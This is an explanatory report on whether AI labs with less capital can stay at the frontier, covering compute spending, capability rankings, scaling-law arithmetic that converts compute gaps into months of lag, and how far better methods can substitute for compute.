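# Can an AI lab with less capital stay at the frontier, and what is a place there worth?

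## What does staying at the AI frontier take, and who has the money for it?

The AI frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date, including unreleased models that outsiders know about. A few labs, organisations that train their own large general-purpose models, work at or near it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are separate companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of Google and Meta. xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of the rocket company SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI. China has several labs, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax.

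The main thing these labs buy is compute, the computing work that AI chips do. During training, the chips process huge quantities of text and practice problems and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses compute every time someone sends a request. More training compute tends to produce a better model, regularly enough that researchers describe the relation with formulas called scaling laws. The labs' compute bills have grown accordingly. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Nearly every lab has a capital disadvantage relative to some rival, meaning it has less money for compute and staff, counting investment, debt, revenue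 and whatever a parent company provides.

### Who is at the frontier

Capability has no natural unit, so testers average many tests into a composite index, and a lab's position usually means its best model's score on one of these. Anthropic and Google both cite the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent benchmarking firm runs. The current version combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the most heavily weighted knowledge-work test, a model works on simulated business projects with thousands of emails, spreadsheets and documents, and must submit finished files. In the most heavily weighted coding test, a model makes changes to open-source software and scores zero for any change that fails a blocking check.

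The index has limitations. It consists mostly of English text, and Artificial Analysis scores visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do part of the grading, and the firm uses a panel of them to limit any bias a judge has towards models from its own family. A model that a lab keeps to itself normally has no score. Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, and the version changed in the autumn of 2026.

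Anthropic leads on the current version. Its Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November 2026 with 65 points, displacing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 57 points in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, against a median of 44 for comparable models. OpenAI has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the eight-point gap is between Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's previous model.

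For some of the other labs, the closest available scores are from before the change of version. At the start of September, xAI's Grok 4.6 had 61, level with OpenAI's best model and behind an earlier Claude model, which led with 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had entered in third place with 57, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Six labs then had a model above 50, up from two in early June, which shows how quickly the labs' scores can converge.

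Google's year shows the risk of reading too much into any single ranking. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) found Google's best model in tenth place in early September, with the flagship promised for June still unreleased. By November, a Google model was the one Anthropic had to beat. Google was rich throughout, so money can explain little of its fall or recovery.

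Points on an index also have no obvious meaning in money or time. Lag is easier to interpret because it is the time a lab takes to reach a level of capability that the leader has already reached. For instance, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a composite of cybersecurity tests, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

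### What the money buys

The final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, accounts for a minority of the lab's research compute. Researchers first run experiments to test methods and data, often at smaller scale, and throw most of the results away. Epoch AI estimated that experiments and other research took most of OpenAI's research-and-development compute in 2024, and sees the same pattern at other labs. The price of a rival's final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of matching that rival, because a lab must also pay for the experiments it needs to decide which run to do.

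Inference is the other big use of compute. OpenAI, with around a billion users, divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, having given research the larger share the year before. Anthropic gives research a much larger share than OpenAI does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which analyses the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 IPO, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion of that, or 27%, and free access to Claude perhaps another $640 million. At least $5.9 billion, about two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. In the first half of 2025, the serving share was as high as 44%, but total compute spending was only $2.33 billion.

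The 27% would probably have been higher if Anthropic had had more chips. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it could supply, so it served less than it could have sold. The research share also includes a good deal of inference, because staff run models all day for their work. (At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has lately doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI.) Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it. Because the same chips can often do either job, every lab has to choose between serving customers, which brings in revenue now, and research, which may bring a better model later. The fewer chips a lab has, the more each use limits the other.

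Staff are also a large cost, but it is hard to tell how large. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* covers Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. According to figures relayed in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), compute made up between 57% and 70% of spending at these companies, and research compute alone made up 58% at Z.ai. Anthropic spent an estimated $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, out of an estimated total of $9.7 billion.

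That estimate drew on press reports of Anthropic's projections, and the accounts the company later filed show different figures. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express, which implies costs of more than $12.6 billion. Pay in shares may explain some of the difference. Operating costs for the first half of 2026, calculated the same way, were about $17 billion, and compute made up a little over half. OpenAI's costs were far larger, at $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts.

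Whether a lab looks profitable depends on how its accounts treat training costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the fees of partners that resell Claude. It still made an operating loss over the first nine months of the year, mostly because of research. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both report profit with and without training costs, and argues that training has become part of the cost of the product. This is right if customers abandon a model soon after a better one appears. If many of them would stay for years, a lab could cut its training budget and keep earning money from its existing model.

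The amount a lab needs to keep up also keeps rising. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew roughly 17-fold in those two years.

The world's stock of AI chips grew about threefold in 2025, compared with fourfold for OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80% within five years. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, since chip supply would start to limit the leaders' growth well before then. But it shows that few labs could keep up with the leaders' recent pace at the same time.

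### Who has how much

Headlines about AI money tend to mix different kinds of amounts. Money raised is what investors have put in or promised. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's total at $126.8 billion in mid-2026, and the November share sale was to bring the company about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. OpenAI's $122 billion of March 2026 was "committed capital", which investors had agreed to provide but which may not all have arrived.

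Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute bill came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace. At the end of September, Anthropic had signed leases and purchase commitments for future compute worth about $900 billion. Only $70.7 billion of this is due within twelve months, and about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, so the total includes compute that Anthropic expects to use well into the 2030s.

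Fast-growing companies like to quote their revenue as a run rate, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year and can be much higher than the revenue they earned that year. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned about $17 billion, which makes a run rate of $68 billion. OpenAI was quoting investors a run rate of $50 billion in October. The two companies' run rates are not quite comparable, because Anthropic books the full price of certain sales through cloud marketplaces and counts the cloud company's cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales.

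Chip counts are the closest thing to a common measure, but they also need converting. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts each fleet of chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on peak speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. Peak speed doesn't measure how much useful work a chip does. Labs also seldom disclose which chips they have, so the estimates rely on electricity use, spending and analysts' reports.

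When an AI lab is a division of a large company, the published figures are for the whole parent company. SpaceX raised $86.25 billion in its share sale, but that money is for rockets and satellites as well as AI, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers, the giant companies that own most of the world's data centres, were on course to put nearly $700 billion into AI in 2026. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter alone, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this spending goes to power contracts and buildings that won't hold chips until later.

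In the table, "est." marks an estimate, and the range in brackets has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Lab | Capital raised | Compute or capital spending | Chips in use, December 2025 (est., H100-equivalents) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122bn committed in the March 2026 round; earlier rounds come on top | About $50bn on compute, planned for 2026 | 1.74m (1.25m–2.19m) | Financial Express; Epoch AI |
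| Google DeepMind | Funds of its parent, Google | No separate figure; Google is one of the hyperscalers that together spend nearly $700bn in 2026 (est.) | 1.58m (1.01m–2.55m) | Axios; Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | $126.8bn by mid-2026, then about $79.4bn from the November share sale | About $40bn a year on compute, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | 1.19m (0.84m–1.72m) | PitchBook; Hindustan Times; Epoch AI |
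| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Funds of its parent, Meta | No separate figure; Meta is also a hyperscaler | 1.00m (0.61m–1.64m) | Epoch AI |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Funds of its parent, SpaceX, which raised $86.25bn in its share sale | No separate figure | 0.62m (0.55m–0.70m) | A News; Epoch AI |
| Chinese labs (MiniMax and Z.ai as examples) | No comparable total | Each far below Anthropic's $9.7bn of total spending in 2025 (est.) | Outside Epoch AI's count | Awesome Capital |

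Google's capital spending and Anthropic's compute bill, both in the spending column, are not directly comparable, because Google pays upfront for data centre equipment that lasts for years, while Anthropic rents chips and pays for them as it uses them. OpenAI also rents, but the size of its lead over Anthropic depends on the measure. At the end of 2025 it had about one and a half times Anthropic's compute, measured in chips, but its cloud bill for the year was nearly two and a half times Anthropic's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, in which case the December chip count would include many new chips that had added little to the annual bill. The gap has probably narrowed since, as Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

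China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai therefore have a much larger capital disadvantage than Anthropic has against OpenAI.

A rich parent company helps a lab less than its size suggests, because the lab has to share the parent's chips with other businesses. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Gemini for business customers. DeepMind shares the rest with businesses such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI guesses that it ends up with a little under half of Google's total. Meta used about half of its chips in mid-2025 for recommendation systems, which choose what people see on Instagram.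 But a lab with a rich parent can have a bad year, as Google's did until the autumn, without having to persuade outside investors to fund the next one.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, devote nearly everything they have to AI models but own almost none of the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Anthropic rents from several of them, including Google. It also rents from xAI's parent, in a deal that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so two of its main suppliers are also its competitors at the frontier. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* concluded from Google's rising capital spending that leadership in AI now requires owning everything from the chips to the finished product. That is hard to accept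 as a general rule, because Anthropic ranked first in November using chips that mostly belong to others. But a lab that rents its chips does depend on suppliers that may one day want them for their own use.

The labs rank differently by chips than they do on the index. Anthropic was third in chips at the end of 2025 and first in capability eleven months later, though by then it had much more compute. Kimi K3, from a lab with a small fraction of the leaders' revenue, reached third place in July. Neither case settles whether less capital means falling behind. That depends on how much capability a given amount of compute produces, how far better methods or imitation can replace compute, and whether a poorer lab can get compute in some other way.

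How much a lab loses by falling behind is a separate question, which depends mostly on customers and competitors. A lab might keep pace on a modest budget but earn little because five others have done the same. A lab that falls three months behind might lose most of its business, or hardly any. If AI that can do most expert intellectual work is only a few years off, those three months could also matter in ways that this year's revenue doesn't reflect.

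## How large a capability gap does a spending gap produce?

A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute will train worse models, but far less than ten times worse, because each further unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. Scaling laws describe how quickly these returns diminish. With a few assumptions, we can also use them to estimate roughly how many months the lab will trail its rival.

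### What tenfold compute buys

In the main phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. A common form of the scaling law is

L = A·C^(−a) + L0

where L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, even to a perfect reader. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−a), is the reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

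*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models loss as 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155), where C is training compute in operations and the constants come from the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law. The second term is the reducible error. Three times the compute cuts it by 16% and ten times cuts it by 30%, while halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute. At 10^24 operations, the total loss is 1.904. Ten times the compute lowers it to 1.843, and a hundred times to 1.800. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first but lowers the loss by less (0.043 against 0.061).

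CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the same pattern in a task closer to practical use, writing computer programs. In its projections, which are now several years old, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to only about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. Users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to apply existing models, so the projections were a poor forecast of what AI would do, but they show how steeply the returns to compute alone can fall.

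The exponent is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier fits and extracts exponents of about 0.05 from two of them, which would mean that ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. Those fits leave out the floor L0, so the 11% applies to the whole loss. At 10^20 operations, the Chinchilla formula gives nearly the same answer, a 10% cut in total loss. At 10^24 it gives only 3%, because most of the loss there is the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models of different sizes with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two.

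Scaling curves can predict very well over moderate ranges. OpenAI fitted one to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, treats the scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope varies with experimental conditions. A curve from 2022 may therefore not hold at today's scale.

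### From a compute gap to a lag

A gap in loss, like a gap in index points, is easier to interpret once converted into a lag. The conversion uses effective compute, which adjusts for better methods: a method that halves the compute needed for a given result counts as doubling a lab's compute. Suppose that two labs have equally good methods, that the richer one has R times the compute of the poorer one, and that the effective compute of both grows by a factor g every year. The poorer lab reaches the richer lab's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. If that takes T years, then g^T = R, and so

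T = ln R / ln g

Gundlach and colleagues assume that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, better hardware by 1.4 and, for the leading labs, higher spending by 3.57. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 14 a year. At that rate, a lab with a third of the leader's compute is five months behind, and one with a tenth is about ten and a half months behind. The lag grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a lab with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 21 months behind.

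Those growth factors come from studies published between 2022 and 2024, but the growth rate of training compute has barely changed since. Hardware and spending together multiplied training compute fivefold a year in the older data, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate. The split between hardware and spending is also similar, with chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold.

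Estimates of software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, have changed much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table combines these rates with fivefold growth in training compute.

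| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year (g) | Lag for a threefold gap | Lag for a tenfold gap | Source of the software rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 5.7 months | 12 months | Epoch AI, low end |
| 2.8-fold | 14-fold | 5.0 months | 10.5 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 3.9 months | 8.1 months | Ho and colleagues |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 3.4 months | 7.1 months | Epoch AI, best guess |
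| 50-fold | 250-fold | 2.4 months | 5.0 months | Epoch AI, high end |

So a tenfold gap probably means a lag of between five months and a year. The software estimates are shaky, since they rely on few models, and Epoch AI found published figures running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. But the lag depends on the logarithm of the assumed rate, so a 25-fold difference in that rate changes the lag in the table by a factor of only 2.4. Even the extreme figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, only reduces the lag for a tenfold gap to 4.8 months.

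Data from Ho and colleagues provide a check that doesn't depend on a rate of software progress. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Meta trained each of three generations of its Llama models with one recipe at several sizes. Within each generation, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, and ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. That is around 70% of the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so a lab with a tenth of the compute would be about eight months behind, and a lab with a third would be about four months behind.

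This estimate is close to the middle of the table, but it depends on only twelve Llama models. Using the lowest of the three Llama slopes changes it to six months, and using the highest changes it to ten. In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier's rate of improvement also nearly doubles around April 2024. At the later rate, a tenfold gap equals a little under seven months.

The implied lags between the largest labs are short. If OpenAI and Anthropic had put the same share of their chips into developing models, OpenAI's 1.5-fold lead in compute at the end of 2025 would have put it five to eight weeks ahead, less than the time between many model releases. The implied lags are longer for the smaller Chinese labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On the central estimate, that gap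 would put each of them at least seven months behind Anthropic. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026.

One possible reason is that the formula assumes labs use equally efficient methods, when their methods differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14–18% of the differences in model performance to the company that made the model. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. If the poorer lab's methods are e times as efficient as the leader's, the lag becomes ln(R/e) / ln g. Methods three times as efficient would reduce a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold, and a seven-month lag to less than four months. At the frontier, though, the same study attributes 80–90% of performance to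 compute. Epoch AI also points out that an improvement both labs adopt doesn't change the ratio between them.

Some improvements favour the richer lab even when both adopt them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. The paper attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to that change of design. If most software progress works this way, a lab with less compute benefits less from it, and using a single g for both labs understates the lag. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of recent models.

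A slowdown in the growth of compute would also lengthen lags, even if the poorer lab performed no worse, because every lab would take longer to make the same progress. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer every year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate while software progress stayed at tenfold a year, the lag for a tenfold gap would rise from 7.1 to 8.6 months. If software progress also fell back to 2.8-fold a year, the lag would be 14 months.

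### A rival whose budget never grows

Gundlach and colleagues were interested in a much weaker competitor: a developer who spends $1,000 on training a model and never raises that budget. They call such models "meek". At the prices they assume, $1,000 bought about 10^20 operations, which was enough for a leading model in 2017. The frontier lab starts from the same point but multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Better algorithms and hardware help both equally, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the frontier lab's 14-fold. After t years, the difference between their losses is

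ΔL = A·(3.9^t·C0)^(−a) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−a)

where C0 is the compute both started with. The floor L0 appears in both losses and cancels out.

The gap starts at zero, reaches 0.12 after a year and peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years. It then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It widens at first because the frontier lab removes error much faster. But the frontier lab soon has little reducible error left, while the meek developer still has plenty and keeps removing it through progress that costs it nothing. After the peak, the meek model's loss falls faster. The timing of the peak is sensitive to the exponent. With 0.057, from an older scaling law, the authors get a peak after about ten years.

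By the tenth year of this scenario, the frontier lab is spending about 340,000 times as much as the meek developer, or some $340 million on a training run, and its loss is only 0.09 lower. By the twentieth year it would have to spend over $110 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, so the later part of the curve can't describe a real frontier lab. This hardly weakens the argument, since a frontier lab that stops scaling up is even easier to approach. The gap also changed little in versions of the scenario where spending growth slows or stops after five years.

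However, the meek model can fall further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. At these growth rates, it matches the frontier model from about half as many years after the start. It is almost five years behind after ten years, and almost ten years behind after twenty. The gap in loss shrinks only because each additional year of progress reduces loss by less.

Loss may not be the measure that matters, so the paper tries several others. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, and the gap in scores also opens and then closes. The frontier model keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The paper also calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to see to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% risk of error. The observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is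 at its peak and about 220, or a long paragraph, after twenty years. People are much worse judges and would need more.

The paper's real-world evidence only partly supports it. Among commercial models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, has come close to the best score at any price. But a cheap model may come from a lab with an enormous training budget, so this shows little about labs with less capital. When the authors used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive.

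The paper also describes ways its argument could fail. The argument assumes that every model learns to imitate the same fixed body of human text. Today's leading models also learn by reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and improve from the results, and the paper leaves open whether its conclusion holds there. A tiny difference in average loss can also accompany a big difference in ability. Very few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, for example, so a model that learns arithmetic in order to predict them lowers its average loss only slightly. And in direct competition, such as a game between two systems, a lead gained through more compute may keep growing.

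### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness. All three researchers behind the earlier paper also worked on this one, which shows that their result depends on how one measures capability. It considers any measure that rises smoothly with compute, or at least never falls, and again compares two developers whose effective compute grows at different exponential rates. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between the developers eventually vanishes on it, and "mighty" otherwise.

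The gap between two developers closes on any measure with a limit, because both keep improving towards that limit and the leader eventually has little left to gain. This applies to every benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, and to loss, which has a floor.

For measures without a ceiling, the gap still closes if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If it grows at least as fast, some gap remains forever. (The proof also needs a technical condition that rules out measures which keep speeding up and slowing down.) This is the threshold because, when compute grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the two developers' logarithms grow at different rates and their ratio approaches a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. The theorem also holds if compute grows as a power of time.

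In practice, this condition is very easy to meet. Raising C from 10^25 to 10^50 operations, far more than anyone could run, increases log log C by only 0.7. Nearly any unbounded measure that people might care about grows faster than that.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who could be choosing between the same two models for their AI coding agents, one from a frontier lab and one from a lab behind it. The first engineer checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so in time this engineer will hardly notice which lab the model came from. The second wants to hand over the longest task the agent can do at a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer will always get more from the frontier model.

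A model's error rate and the length of the tasks it can complete are closely related. If a task has n independent steps and each goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of finishing it is (1 − ε)^n. A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of completing 693. As models' error rates fall towards zero, the gap between those rates closes, but the length of task they can complete rises without limit, as the inverse of the error rate.

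Reliability works the same way when people count it in nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. That count has no upper limit, and a frontier lab keeps its lead on it. The paper ties the error rate to the reducible loss, so with an exponent of 0.155, one more nine would take nearly three million times the effective compute.

Progress on long tasks has been much faster than this predicts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023 for the best models, or grown almost sevenfold a year. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, the loss exponent predicts only 1.8-fold growth. Average loss over ordinary text probably gives too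 little weight to the rare mistakes that ruin a long task, and labs now train directly on such tasks. The paper uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in task length and compute for the other 54%. On the observed trend, a lab seven months behind would handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's.

A model built on a fixed budget can eventually handle the same tasks as a frontier model, but it may get there years later, and the delay grows with the length of the task. Fogelson and colleagues project METR's task-length trend forward from GPT-4 in March 2023, with a fixed-budget developer following the same path at 55% of the speed. They assume that task length doubles every seven months, which is slower than the recent rate. Their figures imply that the fixed-budget model reaches an even chance of success on one-hour tasks 1.6 years after the frontier model, and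 on four-hour tasks 2.6 years after.

### When the poorer lab keeps growing too

Both MIT papers consider a developer whose spending stays flat, but a lab trying to stay at the frontier increases its spending. Anthropic, whose compute bill is now close to $10 billion a quarter, spent only $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. It makes more sense to assume that such a lab's compute stays at a constant fraction of the leader's, say a tenth, and the same algebra then gives a more favourable answer.

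| Measure | Rival on a fixed budget | Rival with a constant tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Measures with a ceiling, such as benchmark scores | Gap closes in the end | Gap closes in the end |
| log log C | Gap stays constant | Gap closes |
| log C, such as the count of nines | Gap grows steadily | Gap stays constant |
| A power of C, such as task length | Gap grows exponentially | Gap grows exponentially, but the ratio stays constant |
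| Lag in months | Grows every year | Stays constant |

The lag in the last row stays constant as long as g does. For a gap to last, the measure must now grow at least as fast as log C, rather than log log C. The gap in loss no longer widens at first. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute always has about 43% more reducible error, so the difference shrinks as the leader's error falls. Ho and colleagues' capability scale follows log C, so the gap on it would stay at about 0.39 units. The lab would always manage tasks about a third as long as the leader can, which would leave it about six hours short when the leader can do nine-hour tasks and sixty hours short when the leader can do ninety-hour tasks.

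A poorer lab's prospects depend first on whether it can keep its compute in proportion to the leader's. If it can, it will stay a roughly constant number of months behind. Otherwise, the lag will grow without limit, even while its benchmark scores converge with the leader's. The lag also lengthens if the leader keeps its best ideas secret, because the poorer lab's effective compute then grows more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues note that scores on measures with a ceiling would still converge as long as some progress is shared, only later.

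Whether a steady lag does lasting harm depends on what people use the models for. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human chess champion, so a better chess program has no extra value to someone who only wants to beat humans. But extra compute still helps when two programs play each other. Fogelson and colleagues' theorems don't cover contests where only the ranking counts, such as a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The leader can win every such contest, even by a margin too small to matter for other uses.

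## Can a lab make up for less compute with better methods or by copying?

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader if its methods were ten times as efficient. It could try to invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But an improvement that both labs adopt leaves the gap unchanged, so each of these approaches narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the leader.

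Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what happens when everyone shares such gains. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations at current chip prices, and f_a converts operations into performance using current algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so any given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But the same improvements also raise the performance that a fixed budget buys (the performance effect), and the biggest budget still buys the most. By the time a small developer can afford a capability that was once exclusive to the leader, the leader has usually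 moved on. The leader's advantage shrinks only on measures with a ceiling.

Leading labs rarely use efficiency gains to spend less, which would let others catch up. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says that frontier labs regularly find "compute multipliers", or ways to train models more efficiently. Many multiply efficiency by about 1.2, some by 2 and a very few by 10. He says labs put the whole gain into training smarter models because such models are worth so much. Amodei was arguing for limits on China's access to chips, but labs' spending on compute has grown since then, which fits his claim.

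### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute can make researchers more inventive. Staff at a poorer lab have to economise, and they can risk trying an untested design because a failed training run costs them less, as Epoch AI points out. DeepSeek, for example, reduced the memory a model needs for long texts and developed a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But richer labs have produced most of the biggest advances. Scaling laws, modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, all came from OpenAI and Google. Richer labs can also pay more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, around twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for purchasing power.

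How much a shortage of compute holds back invention depends on how much compute the experiments need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates this for 36 improvements to the main phase of training that Meta or DeepSeek used in their open models. Nine needed almost no compute. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 on eight H100 chips, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

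The number of operations needed to develop a typical innovation grows about 2.5-fold a year. On current trends, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is still less than 1% of the chips that a lab a tenth of Anthropic's size would have had at the end of 2025. Compute for frontier training runs has been growing faster, at fivefold a year, so each new idea should take up a smaller share of a lab's chips if the lab keeps pace with the leaders.

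These figures understate how much compute it takes to invent new methods, though. Barnett could count only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and much of the later testing at scale. The sample also misses any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret. If a few chips were enough to find good ideas reliably, the labs would have little reason to use most of their research compute for experiments. The richer lab's advantage is probably that it can try more ideas at once and test more of them at full size.

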